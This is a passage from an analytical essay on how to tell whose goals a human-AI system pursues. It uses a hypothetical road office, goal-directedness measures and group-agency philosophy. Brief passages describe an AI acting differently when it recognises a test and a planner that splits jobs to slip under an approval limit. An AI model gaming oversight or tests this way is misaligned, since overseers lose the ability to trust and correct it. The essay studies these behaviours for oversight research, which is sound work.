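In these cases the person acts at the end of the process, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes a claim about the start. It states that people still set the company's research priorities, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If so, the company's researchers are supplying goals even when they approve an agent's code without reading it.

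According to the same report, in the six months up to the summer, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Both figures are consistent with the claim, but neither tests it. OpenAI counts an intervention the same way whether it might redirect the research or just supply a missing password. The intervention figure also covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful. The share of text is a poor guide to who sets the goals, because a five-word instruction like "fix the most dangerous road" can direct a year's work. If an agent wrote one paragraph recommending next quarter's project and a researcher always agreed, planning would still be a tiny part of the agent's output. A better test would be to swap the people who choose between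 projects, or withhold the agents' recommendations from some of them, and see whether the company does different research.

OpenAI's report describes one human decision with a measurable effect. On 7 August the company restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models for the training work under study fell by 59.2%. The amount that went to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The decision therefore had a large effect on the mix of models but very little on total computing power. An investigator at the road office must also choose which outcome to measure, because a refusal that sends the crew from one cheap stretch to another changes the booking but not the number of dangerous roads left unrepaired.

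### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have had to settle who made a decision when a human was at the end of the process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about the data behind that information, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

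The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. It reasoned that companies could otherwise get round the law by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA would not have to give an explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

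The ruling doesn't apply to road repairs, but its reasoning closely fits the approval gate. Whether the person who signs at the end made the decision is determined by how strongly the outcome depends on what reached her, not merely by her power to refuse. Article 22 also gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, but a reviewer with no standard effect would add only a signature.

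The legal test is a rough measurement, though. Like an approval rate, "refused in almost all cases" doesn't show whether the score changed the decision, since banks might have refused many of the same applicants anyway for low income. The CJEU did not investigate this itself and relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank could measure the score's effect by giving its loan officers the same application with different scores and counting how often their answers changed.

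Even a perfect test of who decided would not show whose goal the decision served. If the county has one crew and two equally urgent roads, a coin toss can decide which road comes first, but the coin has no goal. SCHUFA's score may decide who gets a loan, but the goal of avoiding loans that won't be repaid is the bank's. Conversely, an officer who writes the task in January and then goes on leave decides none of the bookings, yet they may all serve her goal.

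In ProPublica's account of Cigna, the list determined which claims the company denied, and the doctors' signatures changed almost nothing. But the list had no goals of its own. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created it, said that Cigna had hired him to find savings and that the system was meant to stop payment for unneeded or harmful care. Executives set those goals years before any particular doctor clicked "submit". A standard effect near zero shows that the approver is not supplying the goals at the gate, but it doesn't show whether they come from the planner, the operator or whoever wrote the task.

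## Testing which goal the whole system pursues

If the crew stays on Mill Lane after the county swaps officers, the approver's wishes don't determine where it goes. The planner's training, the written task and the county's score could each still explain the choice. The county can distinguish between them by changing each one separately and checking whether the crew goes to a different road.

Studying the log for longer would not give the same answer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why with an imaginary AI system that picks treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works for ordinary patients, and observers have seen all the results. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Two accounts of the disease fit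 every earlier result equally well, but a system that had learned one would choose a different treatment for the new patients than a system that had learned the other. In the same way, a hundred bookings on Mill Lane don't show where the crew would go if the county rewrote the task. *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour, also starts from the premise that many mechanisms can fit one set of observations and that well-chosen interventions help to tell them apart.

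### Changing one source at a time

A change is informative only if the candidate goals would then send the crew to different roads. An office that already books Mill Lane most weeks will go on doing so if the county changes the task to "fix the cheapest stretch", and nobody will have learned anything. After each test the county should also restore the old setting and check that the bookings go back, because prices or weather may have moved the crew at the same time. A sensible order is:

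1. The stated task. The county changes "fix the most dangerous road" to "fix the road with the most complaints", in weeks when these are different roads and neither is cheap. If the crew goes where the complaints are, the wording steers the office. If it stays on Mill Lane, the wording has little effect.
2. The approver's ends. With the old wording back in place, the officer judges plans by a new standard, or an officer with different priorities takes over. If the crew moves, the approver's ends reach the outcome.
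3. The planner's objective. The county installs a planner trained for something else, such as preventing accidents. If the crew now goes to the junction, although the officer and the task are the same, the office was following the old planner's objective.
4. The operator's measure. The county replaces cost per mile with accidents prevented, first without retraining the planner and then with retraining. A change in the first stage means that the measure works through people, such as an officer whose bonus depends on it, or through figures that the planner reads. A change only in the second stage means that it works through the planner's training.

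A planner that merely seeks approval will also follow a new officer, so the second test alone can't distinguish it from one that serves the officer's goals. To tell them apart, the county can change what gets through the gate without changing what the officer wants. Suppose she has a standing permission for jobs under £5,000 and the county lowers the limit to £3,000. A planner that serves her goals has no reason to change its proposals, but one that seeks approval may start splitting jobs into pieces under £3,000.

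Changing the sources one at a time can also miss a goal that two sources each support. Suppose the planner tends to propose plan B and the officer's bonus depends on low spending. If the county replaces the planner, the new one proposes A and the officer refuses it. If the county removes the bonus instead, the old planner keeps proposing B and the officer keeps accepting it. Neither change affects what the crew does, so an investigator might conclude that neither source matters. After testing the changes singly, the county should test them in pairs.

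The county should also try some changes that ought to make no difference, such as renaming the roads or shuffling the list. If the bookings change, the office is responding to something other than the roads. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model this way as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They found no significant change in how well the model did when they mirrored the grid, rotated it or swapped the start with the goal.

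*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a limited number of tests may not identify a system's objective if the system can recognise a test and act differently during it. The county should therefore make its changes look routine, which is easy when introducing a new score after a bad winter and harder when closing a road for no visible reason.

### Blocking the usual route

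Next, the county closes Mill Lane to repair crews for a month and leaves everything else alone. The planner has to replan, and the next bookings show what the office was using Mill Lane for:

- If the crew goes to another cheap stretch, low spending was the end and Mill Lane was a means.
- If it goes to a dangerous road, the office was seeking safety, perhaps because its records exaggerated the danger on Mill Lane.
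- If it goes to whichever road the officer wanted that week, her end was guiding the office.
- If it waits for Mill Lane to reopen, the office either cares about that one road or runs on a fixed rule that names it.

The county should note who restored safety. If the planner keeps proposing cheap stretches and the officer keeps refusing until she gets the junction, the office as a whole has restored safety, but only because of her refusals.

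The test also includes reopening the road, to see whether the system drops steps that only the closure made necessary. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A road planner could pick up similar habits. For example, it might reserve a small lorry for a narrow lane while Mill Lane is closed, and keep reserving it after Mill Lane reopens, when the small lorry is no longer needed.

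### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

These tests give clear answers when the crew always moves or never does. A real office will probably move some of the time, so the county also needs to measure how well each candidate goal fits. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

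The calculation starts with a utility function for the candidate goal. A system could pursue that goal well or badly, so for each level of success one finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and how good it is at reaching it. For a single decision, the chance of each option in such a policy is proportional to *e*<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected utility and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. One then takes the policy that best predicts what the system actually did:

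MEG = max<sub>*q*</sub> E [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( ln *q*(*D* | information) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* ranges over the policies just described, *D* is each decision, *n* is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm is higher when *q* gave a higher probability to the choice the system made. The second is the score a random guess would get.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction is that the mouse goes for the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.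 A mouse that gets the cheese every time scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties:

- The scale of the utility function makes no difference. An office scores the same for saving money whether the county counts in pounds or in pence.
- The score is zero for random choices, and highest when the system always takes the one best option. The maximum for a decision with *n* options is ln *n*, so larger decisions allow higher scores.
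- The score is zero for anything the system can't affect. An office can't score for sunny weather, however many sunny weeks it has.

A system that always takes the worst option also gets the maximum score. A mouse that reliably ran away from cheese would score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because always running away is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

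They tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent gained points at a goal square and lost them on a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the agent's score for the real goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that fitted best. With 10% random moves, that function scored 26.1, more than ten times as much as the real goal.

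A second experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it. The score of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Many policies do well at an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour looked like pursuit of those squares alone. The same effect could mislead the county. If the officer would be happy with repairs to any of ten dangerous roads, and the office always mends the one nearest the depot, "mend roads near the depot" may score higher than her goal, even though the office is doing what she wants.

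The measure can't separate ends from means on its own, either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the step as towards the outcome. A booking affects road deaths only through which road the crew mends. The office's score for deaths will therefore never be higher than its score for which road gets mended, even if the office cares only about deaths. The county still needs to block the route to tell which of the two is the end.

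### Scoring the road office

Suppose the officer wants plan A (the most dangerous road) in half the weeks and plan B (the cheapest stretch) in the other half. Each Monday, before seeing the planner's proposal, she tells the investigator which plan she wants. When she wants B, the planner always proposes it. When she wants A, the planner proposes A in 40% of those weeks and B in the other 60%.

If she accepts every plan, the crew does what she wants in 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% of weeks and carries out B in 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. If she instead refuses half of the wrong plans and then gets the right one, she gets A in 70% of the weeks when she wants it. The crew then does what she wants in 85% of all weeks and carries out B in 65%.

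With two options, a goal that predicts the right one in a share *p* of weeks scores *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2, provided that the prediction is equally confident every week. For the compliant officer:

- "Her end": 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + ln 2 = −0.611 + 0.693 = 0.08
- "Choose B": 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.19

For the officer who refuses half the wrong plans:

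- "Her end": 0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + ln 2 = −0.423 + 0.693 = 0.27
- "Choose B": 0.65 ln 0.65 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + ln 2 = −0.647 + 0.693 = 0.05

| | Compliant officer | Refuses half the wrong plans |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals she approves | 100% | 85% |
| Outcome matches her end | 70% | 85% |
| Outcome is B | 80% | 65% |
| Score for "her end" | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Score for "choose B" | 0.19 | 0.05 |

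The goal used to score "her end" has to include what she said on Monday, because the same booking can be right one week and wrong the next. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including instructions in the goal for any system that takes them.

So the same planner, with the same lean towards B, can be part of an office that is easier to predict from B or from the officer's wishes, depending on the officer. The second officer still approves 85% of first proposals, which many people would take as a sign of rubber-stamping. If she refused only one wrong plan in six, the two goals would predict the office equally well. Each would predict 75% of weeks and score 0.13, and she would approve 95% of first proposals. But if the planner answered each refusal with a reworded B that she accepted, her office would get the same scores as the compliant officer's.

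The scores also depend on how often the officer wants each plan. Suppose that after a fatal crash she wants A every week, but the planner still proposes it only 40% of the time. With the compliant officer, B happens in 60% of weeks, and the score for "choose B" falls from 0.19 to 0.02, although the planner follows the same rule and she still accepts everything. Much of the original 0.19 came from weeks when she wanted B anyway. "Her end" also scores 0.02, but only because she fails to get A in most weeks, and correcting for doing worse than chance makes it −0.02. The other officer gets A in 70% of weeks, so "her end" scores 0.08 and "choose B" scores −0.08.

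Recalculating the scores after each intervention is therefore more informative than using either method alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this to tell true goals from ones that happen to fit the usual conditions, but they leave it to future work.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score measures an objective property of a system.

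One reason is that people can describe a goal at any level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. Behaviour may fit a goal with an added condition as well as it fits the shorter version, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between them. The same problem arises in the road office with the goal "give her B when she wants B, and otherwise lean slightly towards B". In the compliant office, this goal predicts B with certainty in half the weeks and with probability 0.6 in the rest. Its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) + ln 2 = 0.36, nearly twice the score for "choose B". It scores higher because it only restates the record as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this danger and avoid the extreme case by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. They mention penalising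 complicated utility functions as an alternative.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't react to it. They imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The causal graph then contains loops, so the usual calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but they need assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A planner that learns what the officer will accept and an officer who learns how much the planner exaggerates are in much the same position.

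Their most general objection is that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. Several descriptions of the system's goal can each predict successfully in their own context, and the score doesn't establish which goal the system really has. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

I think these objections rule out treating "0.19 goal-directed" as an absolute measurement of the road office, but they are much less of a problem for comparing rival goals over the same decisions. Both scores subtract the same random guess, which cancels out, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.08 depends only on how much better one goal predicted the decisions than the other. Anyone who accepts the same records and the same two goals will rank them the same way. The comparison can show that "choose B" is a better description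 than "her end", which is what the two views of the approver disagree about, but it can't show that "choose B" is the best of all possible descriptions.

To keep the comparison fair, the county has to write down the candidate goals before looking at the record and describe them in equal detail. "Her end" and "choose B" each have one adjustable number, how reliably the office pursues the goal. The 0.36 goal has two, one for each kind of week.

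The county can treat a whole week of proposals and refusals as a single decision, with Monday's records and the officer's wishes that day as inputs and a booking as the output. The loop between planner and officer then matters less, because the county doesn't have to work out who is anticipating whom. This approach doesn't show how the planner and officer produce the booking, and it works only while their habits are fairly stable and if the officer's Monday wishes aren't themselves a product of last month's proposals.

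A year's log can also point to the wrong goal by chance. The two goals agree whenever she wants B, so only the weeks when she wants A can separate them, and a year has about 25 of these. The compliant office books B in 60% of them on average, but there is about a 15% chance that it books A more often than B. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 65 such weeks, which would take two and a half years to collect.

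### Agent or device?

A high score for "choose B" does not show that the office is pursuing a goal, because the rule "book B four weeks in five" fits its behaviour just as well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats every system as either a device, which reacts to its inputs by a rule, or an agent, which acts to reach a goal. Its method starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, according to how well each kind of description predicts the system's behaviour.

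Their test case is a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions say that it is trying to reach one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The device descriptions say that its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. Three of the results show how the method works:

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device.
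- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one that it was an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent description still won, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, even though it could be described as "wanting to avoid walls". A simple rule, turning whenever there is a wall in front, explains the same path without any goal.

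For the compliant road office, the rule "book B four weeks in five" and the goal "choose B" give every booking the same probability, so the odds between them stay even however long the log is. Closing Mill Lane makes the predictions differ, because "seek low spending" predicts another cheap stretch, while a rule that names Mill Lane predicts nothing useful.

In another run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. Orseau and colleagues found that a model of a device fit this path better than a model of an agent with one fixed goal, but that a model of an agent that could switch goals fit far better than either. An investigator who assumes that an office has one permanent goal could therefore mistake it for a mere device when it is faithfully following an officer whose goals change.

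### Tests on language models

More recent work looks at real AI models, where failure is harder to interpret. An office that mends the wrong road may be pursuing another goal, or it may just be bad at its job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

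goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose that even a road office fully committed to the officer's goal would choose her preferred road in only 90% of weeks, because of bad records and missing crews, and that choosing at random would pick it in 50%. With the compliant officer, the office scores (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.5 for pursuing her goal. With the officer who refuses half the wrong plans, it scores (85 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or about 0.88.

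In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated building blocks. They tested each ability separately, for instance by asking a model to estimate a block's height from unreliable measurements. Most models did this reasonably well when it was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Most were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. In another test, the model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a set height, and the model could then give up or start again. The county could run a similar test by cancelling a booking at the last minute and seeing whether the office books the same job again.

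Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model took the walls and the goal to be. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many of its mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of purpose. However, they could not reliably change the model's behaviour by editing its internal activity, so they have not shown that the map causes the moves. Similarly, if the road office's inspection records wrongly rate Mill Lane as deadly, a booking there may be a sincere attempt to save lives, so the investigator should judge bookings against the records the office had at the time.

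Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to recognise models that had learned from sparse rewards, which they expect to favour planning ahead. The classifier could distinguish versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B by how sparse their training signal had been, even on a different set of maths problems, though Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary. *IR³* (2026) uses a language model's behaviour to infer the reward the model seems to have learned, so that auditors can check that reward for flaws. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers that saw only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Results from such simple networks may not apply to large language models. No probe of this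 kind would find a composite's goal if part of that goal is in the officer's head.

None of these experiments measured a composite that included a person. They tested simulated agents, small networks and language models, so the road-office scores show how such a measurement could work but are not evidence about any real office. The tools for a first study exist. Mozannar and colleagues have already run Magentic-UI with automatic approval, which is the compliant case. Researchers could run the same tasks with real users, ask them what they want before showing them a plan, and compare how well each candidate goal predicts the results. Software tasks take minutes instead of weeks, so collecting 65 disagreements would not take two and a half years.

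## Deciding whether the goal is the system's own

The road office may be pursuing somebody else's goal, even if low spending predicts its bookings better than any other candidate goal. Suppose a passenger hires a driver to take her to the airport. He looks for another way when he finds the road closed, so by every test of behaviour he is trying to get there. But if she changes her mind halfway, he will drive to the station instead, and once she gets out he stops caring about the airport. He serves her goal because he has goals of his own, such as earning the fare and being home by six.

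The driver's case suggests three criteria for owning a goal: where it came from, who can revise it, and whether it outlasts a change of personnel. Philosophers who study groups add a fourth, whether the group as a whole keeps its judgements consistent. The criteria do not come from a single theory, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same office.

### Origin, revision and changes of personnel

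If the office leans towards cheap stretches because the county scored the planner on cost per mile, the goal came from the county, much as the airport came from the passenger. If that tendency is a by-product of training that nobody chose, it doesn't clearly belong to any outsider. Computer scientists' definitions of an agent differ on whether its goals must be its own. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. In Franklin and Graesser's definition an agent pursues "its own agenda", while in Wooldridge's it acts to meet its "design objectives".

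A goal's origin is weak evidence by itself of whether the goal is the system's own, because people also get many of their goals from others. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares the designers of an AI system to parents, who help shape who their child becomes but aren't normally responsible for what she does as an adult. A tendency that nobody chose may be a fault rather than anyone's goal, like a car's pull to the left.

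The power to revise a goal is better evidence. If the crew's work changes when the officer rewords the goal, the office was working for her, but if it changes only when the score does, the county holds the goal. The goal is more likely to be the office's own if the office changes it from within. Suppose the planner reports that people avoid the patched roads, the officer agrees that comfort matters more than cost, and the two start ranking roads by comfort without anyone at the county asking. If they did this only to prevent complaints that would cost the county money, they would still be trying to keep costs down, just by a different means.

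A formal right to revise the goal matters little if nobody can use it. The county may be entitled to change the office's goal, but it won't if nobody there knows that the planner leans towards plan B.

Another test is whether the goal persists after the people and models are replaced, as a company can go on seeking profit after replacing every director. The county could test the road office by replacing the officer, the planner and the executors one at a time, giving each newcomer a few months to settle in. If the office still pursues low spending after every replacement, the source could be the county's score or the office's routines, such as a proposal form that puts the price at the top and a standing permission for small jobs. Changing only the score would show which it is.

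A system made up of one person and one model will often fail this test, because replacing either changes much of what determines the bookings. A department with thirty officers and a shared rule book could keep a goal for longer.

| | Points to the officer | Points to the county | Points to the office itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | She wrote the task | Its score shaped the planner | The goal arose from how the parts work together |
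| Revision | New wording moves the crew | Only a new score moves the crew | The office changes its aim unprompted |
| Change of personnel | The goal leaves with her | The goal lasts until the score changes | The goal survives new staff, a new model and a new score |
| Consistency | Bookings fit her judgements | Bookings fit the county's policy | Bookings fit the office's recorded judgements, even where most members disagree |

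### When a group is an agent

The consistency criterion comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. In List's later summary, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. A firm can meet the same conditions through its accounts, targets and staff.

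List argues that "the firm wants profit" is more than shorthand for what its managers want, because economists and political scientists need to treat firms and states as agents to explain what they do. When our best explanations can't do without something, as physics can't do without gravity, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Not every collection of people is an agent. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that treating it as one helps to explain what it does overall.

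The road office has the parts of a group agent: inspection records, a standard for ranking jobs, and executors who book crews. But List's argument applies only if we need to refer to the group to explain the bookings. If the officer accepts everything, the planner's preference for cheap stretches explains them, and attributing a further goal to the office adds nothing to the explanation. So a compliant approver makes the office a poor candidate for a group agent in List's sense, although it behaves like an agent. An office in which proposals and refusals shape one another is a better candidate, because neither the planner's standard nor the officer's alone explains the bookings.

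List extends the account to AI by treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic "hardware". He expects the boundaries between kinds of hardware to blur as technology becomes part of social systems, and an office with an approval gate fits that description. But he mostly treats the two kinds separately. People make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. In the road office, the officer is part of the system, while the planner's developers only caused the planner to exist.

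The question remains open for groups that mix humans and AI. David Storrs-Fox opened the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* with a talk titled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" Philosophers also still debate whether groups are agents at all. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions.

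### A vote that contradicts itself

A group that acts on its judgements needs them to be consistent, and voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the county adds an AI cost checker and lets it vote with the planner and the officer. The office's rule is to repair a road if and only if the road is dangerous and the repair is affordable.

| | Is the road dangerous? | Is the repair affordable? | Should we repair it? |
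|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost checker | Yes | No | No |
| Officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. These members disagree about facts and each applies the same rule correctly, unlike the three AI critics whose votes formed a cycle, who had conflicting preferences.

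The county can avoid the contradiction in two ways. If the members vote only on danger and affordability, the crew repairs the road, even though two of the three members oppose the repair. If they vote only on the repair, the crew doesn't do it, and the office has no agreed reason to give a resident who asks why. Whoever picks the procedure therefore decides whether this road is repaired, without casting a vote. The officer could also block the repair under the first procedure by claiming, against her own opinion, that it is unaffordable.

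Voting on premises can even produce a decision that every member opposes. Suppose a repair also requires a free crew, and each member doubts a different condition:

| | Dangerous? | Affordable? | Crew free? | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cost checker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision from majorities on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

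The members' votes still determine the decision, but asking each of them whether to repair the road wouldn't reveal it. According to List, formal results show that the problem extends well beyond majority voting, and that in general a group can't form rational judgements by settling each question purely from its members' views on that question. This is his and Pettit's main reason for thinking that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes.

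An auditor of the road office could list every road recorded as dangerous and affordable to repair, then check how many the crew repaired once it had time. If many were left unrepaired without explanation, the office has no settled judgement that could combine with a goal to guide repairs.

Passing this check proves much less than failing it. An office with a compliant officer passes if the planner is consistent, because the office adopts the planner's judgements. A spreadsheet that multiplies two columns is also consistent. Consistency is evidence that the goal belongs to the whole office only when its members disagree and the office has a way of reaching a joint position, which it then keeps to.

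### What the officer's veto changes

In the original road office nobody votes, and the officer can block a repair but can't initiate one.

If she can veto only the final decision, the contradiction may return. For example, the members decide by majority that the road is dangerous and the repair is affordable, and the planner proposes the job, but the officer refuses because she thinks the road is safe. The file then records that the road is dangerous and the repair is affordable, but that the office chose not to repair it.

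The county could instead record a road as dangerous, or a repair as affordable, only when the planner and the officer both think so. This rule never produces the contradiction as long as each of them is consistent, because if both accept the two premises, both accept the repair. The drawback is that the office has no view on anything they disagree about, such as whether the road is dangerous, and the crew then stays away by default.

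The default lets her block repairs but not order them. Suppose that out of 100 damaged roads the planner would repair 30 and the officer 20, with only eight on both lists. The crew will repair at most those eight. She can veto the other 22 roads on the planner's list, but she can't send the crew to the other 12 on hers. If she approved every proposal, the crew would repair all 30 of the planner's roads. She could get more than eight of her own repaired only if her refusals led the planner to propose different roads.

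Someone watching this office would see crews going only to roads that are both cheap to mend and dangerous. The office might appear to have the goal of mending dangerous roads when it is cheap to do so, although neither the planner nor the officer has that goal. The goal has some claim to be the office's own, since it arises from the combination of the two. But a new officer with a different list would change the set of eight roads, so the goal might not survive the current officer's departure.

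### An extension of the officer

On a rival reading, the composite has no separate goal because the planner and executors are part of the officer's own agency. This view builds on *The Extended Mind*, in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting it automatically. They also consider whether he must have endorsed its contents in the past.

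An officer who accepts the planner's proposals without checking them treats it much as Otto treats his notebook. Her compliance here helps to make the planner part of her, although it earlier seemed to show that she contributes no goals.

The comparison fails because Otto's notebook supplies only the museum's address, while the wish to go there is his own. If someone replaced the address with a shoe shop's and Otto went there, nobody would conclude that he had wanted shoes. Similarly, the planner can extend the officer's knowledge of roads without its preference for cheap ones becoming hers. Otto also chose what to write down, whereas the officer had no part in the planner's training. The reading suits an officer who has decided what the repairs are for and relies on the planner to find them, and in that case the bookings should change when her wishes do.

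### A collaboration under a human principal

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, keeps the human and the machine distinct but denies that the machine acts independently. A self-driving car pursues goals, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or take over. Nyholm judges whether it acts alone by asking who started the activity. A child playing with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. A child raking leaves because a parent told her to is collaborating, even if she does most of the work, because the parent set the goal and checks the results. The car is like the child raking leaves because it doesn't decide for itself to make a trip, such as one to the grocery store.

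By this account, a planner working from a written task serves whoever wrote it, but more than one person can be in charge. Nyholm describes a car whose maker monitors it and updates its software, so the traveller sets the goal while the company determines how the car pursues it. In his sense, a supervisor would also step in if the results were wrong. A compliant officer wouldn't, so she isn't the supervisor, whatever her job title. The county might be the supervisor if it reads the accident figures and acts on them.

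Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that people supervise such machines but denies that this makes the two collaborators. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike strangers who happen to walk side by side. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, each intends that *they* walk, each intends to do so in a way that fits the other's intention and plans, and both know this. A passenger and her self-driving car needn't share such an intention, since she may intend to use the car to get home while it merely drives to an address. Putting one party in command doesn't make them collaborators either, because they would still need the shared intention.

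Köhler concludes that such a car is an instrument, though also an agent, like a horse or a police dog. The road planner fits this description at least as well, since it can fill the officer's queue without intending that the two of them mend roads together. But the dispute makes little difference to who owns the goal. A parent's purpose in having the leaves raked and a handler's purpose in sending a dog after a suspect both belong to a human, and we can't tell from either theory whether the road office's purpose belongs to the officer or to someone at the county.

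### An instrument of the county

Korinek and Balwit offer a more definite answer. They call an AI system "directly aligned" if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they note that different parties might do each. In the road office, the main candidate for operator is the county, which the officer also works for.

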